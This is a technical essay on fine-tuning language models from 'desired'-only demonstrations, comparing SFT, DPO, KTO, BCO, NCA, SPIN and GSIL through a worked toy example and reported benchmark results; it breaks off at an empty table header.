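The formula in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) weights each accepted sample by π/π_ref. This weight rises as a sample becomes more likely, which matches the gradient of the true acceptance rate. The weight in the desired-only loss, which is derived from DPO, falls instead. That is the wrong direction if the aim is to maximize acceptance, but it can still make sense for a developer who distrusts the labels or wants to keep a variety of responses.

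Actual filters only approximate conditioning on success. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of filtering the same number of attempts for every prompt. The model may need many attempts to get a hard prompt right, so a fixed number can leave that prompt with no training samples.

### Demonstrations from somewhere else

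Now suppose that people wrote the desired samples without looking at the model's output, and that the numbers are unchanged, with A and B each making up half of the demonstrations. Under the filtering account, those numbers meant that reviewers accept A four times as often as B. Here they may only mean that the writers found both equally natural. A's large log-ratio reflects how rarely the reference model writes A, and is weak evidence of what the writers would have preferred.

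Imitating demonstrations written elsewhere also carries no guarantee against making the model worse. Suppose reviewers would accept A and B 30% of the time and C 90% of the time, but none of the demonstrations are C. If the reference model produces C half the time, its acceptance rate is 0.6, while a model that copies the demonstrations perfectly gets 0.3. Training on the reference model's own accepted samples could not have caused this drop, because most of those samples would have been C. Proofs that SFT improves a policy therefore depend on how they define the reference distribution. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), for instance, defines it as the distribution that the demonstrations come from. That is the starting model when the demonstrations are its own filtered outputs, but not when they were written elsewhere.

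Long demonstrations are hard to treat as filtered outputs of the reference model. If a prompt has a single demonstration, and the reference model gives it a probability of e^−300, a filter that passed only that response would accept at most a fraction e^−300 of the model's outputs.

This ability to move beyond the reference model is also the reason to use demonstrations. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found that base models often answered school math problems with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for steps. Running DPO directly on the base model with 10,000 examples barely helped. Using less than 10% of the data budget for SFT first taught the model the format and raised scores on math benchmarks by 15–20%. Imitation taught the format faster than conditioning on the base model's rare successes would have, but the gain came from the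 quality of the demonstrations.

### Is SFT a form of implicit reward learning?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, make a stronger claim, which would cover demonstrations from any source. They argue that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward, the same kind of reward that DPO learns. Their starting point is to minimize

D(π, p+) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

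where D is one of a family of measures called f-divergences. Each of these averages some convex function f of the ratio π/p+ over the data. The function has a convex conjugate, f*(t), defined as the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. Using it, they turn the problem into a search over rewards, in which each candidate reward r contributes a term E[f*(−r)] on the data and a term for the best policy under that reward. The best-policy term is DPO's original objective, whose solution they already know, so they can replace r with β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt.

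For D they choose total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. They give its conjugate as f*(t) = t. The constants then cancel, and what is left to maximize is

E[β log π(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from p+.

The second term does not depend on π, so it drops out of the gradient and leaves SFT.

For total variation, f(u) is ½|u − 1|, and its conjugate equals t only between −½ and ½ and is infinite outside that range. The problem is that Wang and colleagues restrict the reward to this range partway through their proof, then drop the restriction before substituting the log-ratio. With the restriction in place, any two rewards differ by at most 1, so training can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

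In the toy case with β = 1, total variation plus the KL penalty is smallest when A, B and C have probabilities 0.176, 0.5 and 0.324. The SFT solution scores 0.916 on that objective, worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.5. At β = 0.1, the permitted factor is about 22,000 and the minimum is nearly identical to p+. So the claimed identity is at best an approximation, which is good in this example when β is small.

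If f*(t) = t for every t, the corresponding f is zero when π equals p+ and infinite otherwise. The policy must then copy the data exactly, which gives SFT. The KL term has no effect because only one policy is permissible.

Because SFT lacks a term to hold the model near its starting point, Wang and colleagues suggest using a lower learning rate. When they cut the SFT learning rate for Mistral 7B from 2×10^−5 to 10^−6 and then ran DPO as usual, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. For Llama 3 8B, with a smaller cut, it rose from 17.3% to 19.4%. The SFT models themselves improved by a point or less, from 5.7% to 6.7% for Mistral.

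These results support gentle SFT before DPO, but they provide little evidence about implicit rewards. Overfitting at the standard learning rate would also explain the improvement, most of which appeared only after training on rejected responses. Not every combination benefited. With SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, in place of DPO on Mistral, the win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

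A second experiment is more relevant to the desired-only loss. Wang and colleagues derived objectives from other f-divergences that keep the reference model in the gradient. For the squared Hellinger distance, they maximize 1 − 1/(1 + log(π/π_ref)) on the demonstrations, apart from a correction for state values. Its gradient weight falls as a sample becomes more likely, as the desired-only loss's does. When DPO followed, Mistral's win rate was 23.6% with this objective and 21.5% with ordinary SFT at the reduced learning rate, while Llama's was 19.6% and 19.4%. Before DPO, the objective did slightly worse than SFT on both models. A shrinking weight may therefore help prepare a model for later preference training, but the evidence is limited.

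### Every policy has an implicit reward

Even if the derivation were flawless, the existence of an implicit reward would not show that a model has learned a preference. Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference model is optimal, under DPO's original objective, for the reward r = β log(π/π_ref). This includes a model fine-tuned on random strings, whose implicit reward would favour those strings.

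*GFT* (2026) and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treat SFT as a policy gradient, which raises a similar problem. Sampling from the current model instead of the data requires a correction factor, p+/π, which takes the place of the reward. This factor changes as the model learns, but a reward that represented someone's preferences would not. In the toy case, the factor is 5 for A, 1.25 for B and 0 for C when training begins, and 1, 1 and 0 when it ends.

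An unrestricted log-ratio can fit any policy, but a reward becomes informative when something restricts it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) asked why reinforcement learning with a separate reward model often beats direct fine-tuning on the same data. Their experiments best supported the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Training first finds a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for rewards of that kind.

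A reward can also be tested on responses outside the demonstrations, as Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Imitation*. They too argue that SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, and they note that the demonstrations determine this reward only up to changes that leave the best policy the same. After SFT on 100,000 demonstrations, they scored each token of the model's new responses by how much its log-probability had risen since a checkpoint halfway through SFT, then trained the model further on those scores.

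On four base models and three benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the resulting model to the SFT model in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Without the halfway checkpoint as a baseline, the figure dropped to between 40% and 51%, partly because raw log-probabilities favour short answers. The log-ratio therefore contained information useful for further training. But this training used no new judgements, so the gain may come from pushing the model further in the direction it had already moved during the second half of SFT. The experiment did not test whether the recovered reward would be lower for a fluent response that the demonstrators would have rejected.

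## Where a lone "desired" label gets its baseline

A "desired" label is informative about preferences only if some other response could have received a worse label. In a DPO pair, the rejected response provides that contrast. But if a developer sees only responses marked "desired", the labels could have come from a demanding reviewer or from one who approves of everything. To learn a preference from such labels, a method needs a level of reward that a desired sample is supposed to exceed, and this baseline has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

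### Separating the labels from the regularizer

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, rewrote the DPO loss so that the labels appear in only one part of it. Take one prompt and draw two responses, y₁ and y₂, from some distribution μ. Let r be the implicit reward, d the difference r(y₁) − r(y₂), and p the probability that people prefer y₁. The expected DPO loss on this pair is

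−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Because log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d, this equals

−(p − ½) d − ½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

People's preferences affect only the term −(p − ½)d. The rest of the loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d), which is smallest when d = 0.

Averaging over all pairs gives each response a score,

s(y) = E[p(y preferred to y′)] − ½, with y′ drawn from μ,

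and turns the DPO loss, again up to a constant, into

−β E[s(y) log π(y)] + ½ E[KL(fair coin ‖ coin with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))].

A response's score is the share of comparisons it would win, minus one half, and these scores average zero over μ. In the toy case with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and with pairs drawn from the reference model, A and B each score 0.116 and C scores −0.116. The label term therefore raises the log-probabilities of A and B and lowers that of C. The KL term is a regularizer that pulls all log-ratios towards each other. If μ covers every response, the regularizer is zero only when π = π_ref, because the log-ratios must all be equal and the probabilities must sum to one.

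Real data sets label very few of the possible responses. Ordinary DPO amounts to estimating the regularizer from the labelled responses alone, so its loss stays the same when both responses in a pair become less likely by the same factor. Guo and colleagues restore the unlabelled responses' contribution with little extra computation by treating them all as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

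### When every label is "desired"

For feedback on single responses, Guo and colleagues define the score as a response's label minus the average label for that prompt. Suppose a reviewer labels a representative sample of the reference model's outputs, giving +½ to A and B and −½ to C. A and B together make up half the sample, so the average label is zero and each score equals its label. With β = 1 and a regularizer weight of 4, the best model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25.

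Without the labelled samples of C, the average label rises to ½ and the scores of A and B drop to zero. The label term vanishes, leaving only the regularizer, so the best model is the reference model, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Collecting more samples of A and B or replacing every ½ with five stars doesn't change this. Guo and colleagues don't state it, but their formula directly implies that a version of DPO that keeps to its own decomposition learns nothing from data in which every label is "desired".

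If the regularizer covers only the labelled responses, there is no longer a single best model. Any model that keeps B four times as likely as A is optimal, including one that gives C a probability of 0.9. This result is still not evidence that A and B are good.

Guo and colleagues' version of the method for binary feedback can learn from desired labels alone because it doesn't subtract an average. It treats each response separately, and with one response per prompt, the average would be that response's own label, so subtracting it would reduce every label to zero, including the undesired ones. They use labels of +½ and −½ directly, which amounts to assuming that the average is zero. They also reweight the loss so that desired and undesired samples count equally, which is possible when only 1% of the samples are of one kind but not when one kind is absent. If the labels were 1 and 0 and the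 proportion of desired samples were known to be α, a desired sample would instead score 1 − α.

### The reference model as the baseline

The same algebra splits the desired-only loss:

−log σ(r) = −½ r − ½ log σ(r) − ½ log σ(−r).

The desired-only loss is the DPO loss for a response that is always preferred to an alternative with an implicit reward of zero, although nobody made that comparison. At the optimum of DPO's original objective, an implicit reward of zero corresponds to a true reward of β log Z, a kind of average over the reference model's outputs. In the toy case, β log Z is 0.620, which is below the rewards of A and B and above that of C, so the assumed preference is correct for A and B. It would be wrong for any demonstration with a true reward below β log Z. DPO's original objective would make such a response less likely, while the desired-only loss makes it more likely.

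*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) lets developers choose whether training raises or lowers preferred responses. Its APO-zero loss raises preferred responses above a log-ratio of zero and pushes rejected ones below it. APO-down lowers both, the rejected response by more. It is meant for models that already write better responses than the preferred ones in the data. The APO-down loss is σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If there is no rejected response and r_l is fixed at zero, the two terms cancel and the desired sample has no effect. The same label can therefore raise a response or do nothing, depending on whether the developer believes the model is already better than the data.

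The desired-only loss, whose gradient weight is σ(−r), falls when the probabilities of all desired samples rise together. With β = 1, doubling the probabilities of A and B at C's expense lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.405. The same change would not affect DPO's loss on a comparison between A and B.

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) limits this rise. In the form given by *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), its loss also counts the chosen response as possible noise. Keeping only the terms for the chosen response leaves

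−log σ(r) − ½ log σ(−r).

The gradient weight is now σ(−r) − ½σ(r). It starts at 0.25, reaches zero at r = log 2, and is negative beyond that, so training then lowers the sample's probability. With β = 2, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities 0.141, 0.566 and 0.293. Unlike the desired-only loss, this one leaves C some probability, but the amount depends on β and the factor of ½, not on any judgement of C.

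### KTO's moving reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, on prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. The reference point, z₀, is therefore the average log-ratio of the current model's own outputs, which is KL(π ‖ π_ref). With default settings, the loss on a desired sample is

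1 − σ(β(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z₀)).

If t is the quantity inside σ, the gradient weight is σ(t)σ(−t), apart from a factor of β. It peaks at ¼ for a sample at the reference point and falls towards zero on both sides. At t = −4 the weight is 0.018, whereas the desired-only loss gives a weight of 0.982 to a sample with an implicit reward of −4.

Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in giving little weight to "desired" responses to which the model assigns very low probability, since these may be mislabelled, but they note that KTO may also ignore samples that are hard but important. Guo and colleagues suspect that this low weighting did harm in one of their runs, which used both desired and undesired labels. The average response grew from 114 to 236 tokens and the win rate fell by 6.64%. They think training on earlier samples made later desired samples unlikely, and KTO then gave those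 samples too little weight to make them likely again.

If all rewards rise together, so does z₀. Doubling the probabilities of A and B in the toy case raises both log-ratios by log 2, but z₀ also rises from zero to log 2, so the loss is back at its initial 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that because blunt increases like this don't lower the loss, the model is forced to learn what specifically makes a response desirable.

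With only desired samples, that argument is weak. KTO treats z₀ as a constant when computing gradients, so each update still raises the probabilities of A and B even though the loss doesn't improve. After the doubling, KTO's weight is still at its maximum of ¼, while the desired-only loss's weight has dropped from ½ to ⅓. The moving reference point keeps training from slowing as it would with the fixed baseline. With β = 1, updates in the toy case balance only once A and B each have probability 0.5, which is the SFT solution. The match is exact only because A and B are equally common in the data, but it shows that the KL term in KTO does not act as a penalty holding the model near the reference. Undesired samples would add a downward push, and KTO needs them for the contrast that Ethayarajh and colleagues describe.

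Sampling from the model to compute z₀ is too slow in practice, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If all the desired samples share a polite opening, learning it raises the mismatched log-ratios too, and z₀ offsets part of the gain. If each response becomes more likely only after its own prompt, the estimate can stay at zero, and the loss is then the desired half of APO-zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting z₀ to zero when the reference model has already had SFT on the same desired samples.

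Removing z₀ from KTO lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a math benchmark, and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Replacing σ with log σ, the form used in DPO and the desired-only loss, lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4 points. The shape of the loss mattered more than the reference point, at least with equal numbers of desired and undesired responses. In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desired responses but kept all the undesired ones.

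According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used KTO implementation, the data should "in theory" contain at least one desired and one undesired response, but some users have successfully trained on desired responses alone. The documentation gives no results for those runs. It recommends keeping the ratio of total desired weight to total undesired weight between 1:1 and 4:3, which is impossible without undesired samples. The same software offers an unpaired APO-zero loss for developers who believe the desired responses are better than the model's default output.

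### BCO's running average

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down method whose positive half, without a shift, is the desired-only loss. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived it from an upper bound on the DPO loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l).

The loss of a classifier that sorts responses into good and bad is an upper bound on the DPO loss, because (1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l)) is always greater than 1 + e^(r_l − r_w). The logarithm of the first expression is the classifier's loss and the logarithm of the second is the DPO loss, so reducing the classifier's loss limits how large the DPO loss can be.

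The desired-response term on the right-hand side gives no such guarantee by itself. Suppose training raises the implicit reward of a desired response to 2 and that of a response people would reject to 4. The desired-only loss is 0.127, close to its minimum of 0, while the DPO loss for the pair is 2.127, about three times its starting value. The problem would have been visible in the term for the rejected response, which would have been 4.018.

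Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a shift, δ, from both rewards, which leaves their difference unchanged. The bound is tightest when δ lies halfway between the two rewards. BCO therefore sets δ to the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and tracks it with a moving average. The gradient weight on a desired sample is then σ(δ − r). If all rewards rise together, δ rises too, and the weights return to their earlier values.

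In a test with StableLM-2-1.6B, a small language model, the shift raised the model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses from 12.2% to 13.8%. Also reweighting the thumbs-down data to match the prompts in the thumbs-up data raised it to 16.2%.

Without thumbs-down data, one of the two averages in δ doesn't exist. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* asks for a data set of chosen and rejected responses and mentions no exception for chosen responses alone. A developer could use the average reward of the desired samples as δ. If gradients treat it as a constant, a typical sample keeps a weight near ½ however far the rewards rise, so training doesn't slow down as it does under the desired-only loss. If gradients also pass through δ, a common rise in reward has no effect, and the loss in the toy case becomes

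−½ log σ((r(A) − r(B))/2) − ½ log σ((r(B) − r(A))/2).

This has the same form as the regularizer in Guo and colleagues' decomposition. It is smallest when A and B have equal log-ratios, and minimizing it does not require raising either one.

A single δ is also used for every prompt, although the term it replaces, β log Z(x), varies by prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) addresses this by learning a baseline V(x) alongside the model, using single responses with numerical rewards. Its loss subtracts V(x) and β times the response's log-ratio from the reward, then squares the result. Using one baseline value for a whole batch hurt performance. If every response has a reward of 1, however, setting V(x) = 1 and leaving the model unchanged brings the loss to zero, so the model again learns nothing from the label.

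The table gives the final probabilities in the toy case for β = 1, with the same samples of A and B each time and no rejected responses.

| Loss | Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's label term with the full regularizer | Average label | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Desired terms of NCA | Zero log-ratio, with a noise term | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Desired-only loss | Zero log-ratio | 0.361 | 0.639 | 0 |
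| Desired half of BCO | Average desired reward, treated as constant | 0.387 | 0.613 | 0 |
| Desired half of APO-zero, or KTO with z₀ = 0 | Zero log-ratio | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Desired half of KTO | KL(π ‖ π_ref), treated as constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A developer can't tell from the desired samples which row is right, because that depends partly on how good C is. The developer can draw as many samples of C as they want from the reference model, but those samples are unlabeled.

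## Treating the reference model's own outputs as negatives

The simplest way to use unlabelled samples of C is to mark them all as rejected. A developer who has only demonstrations can sample a response from the model for each prompt and train as if somebody had preferred the demonstration to that response. Several methods that need only demonstrations work this way, so they do use negative examples, although nobody has judged them.

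### A log-ratio as a classifier

Mix equal numbers of desired samples and reference-model outputs, then pick one response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the desired samples is

p+/(p+ + π_ref) = σ(log(p+/π_ref)).

In the toy case this is 0.833 for A, 0.556 for B and 0 for C. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a family of image generators, estimate such probabilities with a separate classifier network. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, did without the extra network. They put the model being trained in place of the unknown p+, so that σ(log(π/π_ref)) is the classifier's output, and minimized the usual classification loss

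−E[log σ(log(π/π_ref))] − E[log(1 − σ(log(π/π_ref)))],

where the first average is over p+ and the second over π_ref.

The first term is the desired-only loss at β = 1. The second includes C, which makes up half of the reference model's outputs. The optimal classifier outputs σ(log(p+/π_ref)), which only the model π = p+ produces. The solution to the toy example therefore assigns 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B and 0 to C, whereas the first term alone gave 0.361 to A and 0.639 to B.

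SFT has the same optimum, and the two gradients are also closely related. Write d for the classifier's output. The gradient of Zheng and colleagues' loss is

Σ (1 − d)(π − p+) ∇log π,

and the SFT gradient is the same sum without the factor 1 − d. At the start of training d is ½ for every response, so the first update is, on average, half an SFT update. The negatives cancel out at that point because the average of ∇log π over a model's own outputs is zero, which follows from the probabilities summing to one. Only later does the factor 1 − d vary, giving less weight to responses that have become more likely than under the reference model.

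The negatives can still matter when the model cannot represent p+ exactly. Zheng and colleagues argue that SFT-style training then spreads probability too widely, because forward KL penalizes every omission, and that this makes generated images blurry. They tested their method on image generators that ordinary training had stopped improving, and measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). It fell from 1.60 to 0.97 on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels and from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512×512. These results took many rounds, each using the previous round's best model as the reference.

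The only aim in that setting is to match the data, so Zheng and colleagues call their method "distribution alignment" and contrast it with the "preference learning" of DPO. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the method for a similar purpose in text. The desired samples are the outputs of a slow language model, and a faster copy learns to reproduce them in fewer steps.

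### What a small β does

The log-probability of an image or a long response can run into the thousands, which would push σ very close to 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by a β that is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying by β also changes the optimum, and this effect is easiest to derive for pairs.

Suppose a data set draws its chosen responses from p_chosen and, independently, its rejected responses from p_rejected. Take any two responses, y₁ and y₂. They appear together with y₁ as the chosen one in proportion to p_chosen(y₁)p_rejected(y₂), and with y₂ as the chosen one in proportion to p_chosen(y₂)p_rejected(y₁). The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) equals the share in which y₁ is chosen, where r is the implicit reward. That requires

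r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log(p_chosen(y₁)/p_rejected(y₁)) − log(p_chosen(y₂)/p_rejected(y₂)).

Setting r equal to log(p_chosen/p_rejected) plus a constant satisfies this for every pair at once. Since r = β log(π/π_ref), the best model is

π ∝ (p_chosen/p_rejected)^(1/β) π_ref.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves this result by differentiating the loss. The result holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences.

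When the chosen responses are desired samples and the rejected ones are outputs of the frozen reference model, the formula becomes π ∝ p+^(1/β) π_ref^(1−1/β). A is five times as common among the desired samples as in the reference model's output, and B is 1.25 times as common, so A's ratio is four times B's. The loss raises this factor of four to the power 1/β. The best model is (0.5, 0.5, 0) at β = 1 and (0.8, 0.2, 0) at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, it gives B about four millionths of the probability and A the rest.

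A β of 0.1 is a common setting in DPO, where people usually think of β as the strength of a leash on the model. Pan and colleagues also show that the same distribution minimizes

KL(π ‖ p_chosen) − KL(π ‖ p_rejected) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

When p_rejected is π_ref, the last two terms combine into −(1 − β) KL(π ‖ π_ref). The objective therefore rewards distance from the reference model when β is below 1 and penalizes it only when β is above 1. At β = 1, the combined term is zero and the objective reduces to plain imitation.

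A small β thus amplifies whatever distinguishes desired samples from typical output. Suppose 20% of the demonstrations end with a follow-up question, compared with 10% of the reference model's responses, and the two do not differ in any other way. The best model at β = 1 ends 20% of its responses with a question. At β = 0.1, it does so 99.7% of the time.

This extrapolation can be useful. Zheng and colleagues compare it to guidance, a standard technique in image generation that exaggerates the difference between a good model and a worse one to get sharper pictures. It also makes sense when the desired samples are the reference model's own accepted outputs. In that case p+/π_ref is proportional to the reviewer's acceptance rate, so β = 0.5 gives the same result as two rounds of filtering, and β = 0.1 the same as ten. When the demonstrations come from elsewhere, the ratio measures only how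 unusual a response is for the model, and there may be no reason to want responses more unusual than the demonstrations.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) applies the pairwise loss repeatedly. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already had SFT and reuse its SFT data. In each round, the current model π_t writes a response y′ to every prompt, and training then minimizes

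−log σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))),

where y is the response in the data set. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the chosen response, the model's answer as the rejected one, and π_t as the reference model. The trained model becomes π_{t+1}, writes new responses, and serves as the reference for the next round.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process can stop only at p+. If π_t already equals p+, leaving the model unchanged minimizes the loss. In that case y and y′ come from the same distribution, so the difference between their implicit rewards averages zero for any candidate model. Because the loss is convex, its average is then at least its value at zero, which is the unchanged model's loss. If π_t differs from p+, another model achieves a lower loss for some β. A model that copied p+ would have a positive average difference, which lowers the loss when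 β is small enough. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 overview of the mathematics of alignment, accordingly classifies SPIN as adversarial imitation whose goal is a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

Training that can stop only at p+ is not guaranteed to reach it. Chen and colleagues also derive the update for a fully trained round, π_{t+1} ∝ π_t (p+/π_t)^(1/β), which is the pairwise optimum with π_t as both the reference and the source of negatives. They take this update as further evidence that training converges, since it raises the probability of responses that are too rare and lowers that of responses that are too common. But the update can overshoot. Each round multiplies the gap between any two responses' log-odds under the model and their log-odds under p+ by 1 − 1/β, so the gap shrinks only if β is above 0.5.

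In the toy case with β = 0.5, A and B get 0.8 and 0.2 after the first round, 0.2 and 0.8 after the second, and keep alternating. With β = 0.1, the swings grow ninefold each round on the log scale. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for their first three rounds, but their runs did not behave this way, presumably because two passes through the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the minimum. The early updates of each round point towards p+ for any β, so stopping early avoids the overshoot that the formula predicts.

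Chen and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-SFT, a Mistral 7B model trained with SFT on UltraChat200k. This dataset contains 200,000 dialogues selected from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million written with OpenAI's models. The experiments used 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. The table gives percentage scores for GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and the average over six benchmarks, including these two.

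| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model at the start | 26.76 | 43.73 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 63.16 |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 61.31 |
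| SPIN, round 4, followed by that DPO | 37.98 | 60.07 | 64.05 |

SPIN improved the model with data on which further SFT had stopped helping. Its average score also beat that of DPO trained on judged pairs. The gains were uneven, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. Chen and colleagues read the small gain in round 4 as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they had also cut the learning rate fivefold after round 2 and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for round 4, and either change would reduce a round's effect. At β = 5, even a fully trained round closes only a fifth of the remaining gap.

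Running DPO after SPIN raised the TruthfulQA score by another five points. DPO's judged pairs apparently contained information that the comparison between demonstrations and model outputs lacked, although they also came with new prompts and responses.

### Scoring desired samples and negatives separately

Like DPO, SPIN can make both responses in a pair less likely, including the demonstration the model is supposed to learn. In *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) observed that during SPIN training, the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell below zero while the reward of the model's own outputs fell further.

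Their alternative, generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), starts from the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ p+). Adding and subtracting log π_t turns the task of minimizing it into that of maximizing

E[log(p+/π_t)] − KL(π ‖ π_t), with both terms averaged over the outputs of π.

This is DPO's original objective with log(p+/π_t) as the reward and a β of 1. Its solution is π_t × (p+/π_t) = p+. The normalizing constant Z is the sum of p+ over all responses, which is 1, so log Z is zero and needs no second response to cancel it. That is why each sample can have its own term in the loss. The reward is unknown, but a classifier can estimate it, and Xiao and colleagues use the model's log-ratio as that classifier:

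−E[log σ(β log(π/π_t) + c)] − E[log(1 − σ(β log(π/π_t) + c))],

with the first average over demonstrations and the second over samples from π_t. The constant c is adjustable. With β = 1 and c = 0 this is the loss of Direct Discriminative Optimization, and in general it is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down loss of BCO, with a fixed shift and the model's own outputs in place of the thumbs-down data. Xiao and colleagues also try other classification losses, such as hinge and Brier.

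The proof that the optimum is p+ depends on β = 1. With a smaller β, the loss extrapolates as the pairwise loss does, but c affects how far. In the toy case at β = 0.5, the optimum is about (0.60, 0.40, 0) when c = 0. The optimum equals the pairwise solution of (0.8, 0.2, 0) when c = 0.57, the value at which the classifier's optimal probabilities sum to one without adjustment. The pairwise loss does not require this tuning because constants cancel.

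Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, a preference data set, and discarded the rejected ones. With the logistic loss, GSIL scored 31.84 on GSM8K, against 28.63 for SPIN and 28.13 for SFT. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GSIL scored 36.58, SPIN 31.70 and SFT 26.82. The implicit reward of the demonstrations stayed positive throughout, which they think explains the advantage in mathematics and code, where the demonstrated answer is likely to be the correct one. Two further rounds raised HumanEval to 42.15 but lowered GSM8K slightly, to 30.51.

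A small β and a larger c generally worked best. In the loss as written, a larger c lowers the gradient weight on a demonstration, σ(−r − c), and raises the weight on a negative, σ(r + c). Both findings therefore suggest that penalizing the model's own outputs more strongly helped on these benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues instead interpret c as extra weight on the demonstrations, which is inconsistent with their loss.

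Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a similar two-term loss in *SPACE* to address SPIN's instability. In their runs, SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then declined. They point out that when the model's response is identical to the demonstration, the gap between the rewards is zero for every possible model, so SPIN's loss provides no training signal. With separate terms, the same response counts once as desired and once as a negative, and the sum −log σ(r) − log σ(−r) is smallest at r = 0, which keeps the response's probability unchanged.

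The complaint is right about identical responses, but not about every case in which the model has matched the data. If a prompt has several good responses and π_t = p+, most pairs contain two different ones, and the average pairwise loss still has a single best model, by the convexity argument above. The problem is most serious for prompts with only one demonstrated answer. On their two 7-billion-parameter models, the separate terms raised scores on individual benchmarks by up to 12 points, and 50,000 demonstrations gave better results than SFT on 200,000.

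Giving demonstrations a higher reward than the model's own responses doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to write them. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that SPIN gave demonstrations higher implicit rewards than the model's own responses but lower log-probabilities. This can happen because the implicit reward measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since the last round, so a demonstration that started out very unlikely can improve a lot and still be unlikely. Their version of SPIN drops the reference model from the reward and adds a comparison between the current model's outputs and those of the initial model.

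### Negatives from the current model

SPIN updates the negatives and the reference model together. Pan and colleagues study a version of online DPO, meaning DPO with fresh samples during training, in which the reference model stays frozen and only the negatives come from the current model. Where this process settles follows from the pairwise optimum. At a resting point, the model that produces the negatives is also the best response to them, so p_rejected = π:

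π ∝ (p+/π)^(1/β) π_ref.

Collecting the powers of π on the left and taking the appropriate root gives

π ∝ p+^(1/(1+β)) π_ref^(β/(1+β)).

This is the geometric average that minimizes KL(π ‖ p+) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The loss has the same stationary point as KL-regularized imitation with λ = β, even though it is written like a preference-learning loss. In the toy case, β = 0.1 gives about (0.47, 0.53, 0), which is close to the demonstrations but shifted slightly towards the reference model.

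| β | A and B with frozen-reference negatives | A and B with current-model negatives |
|---|---|---|
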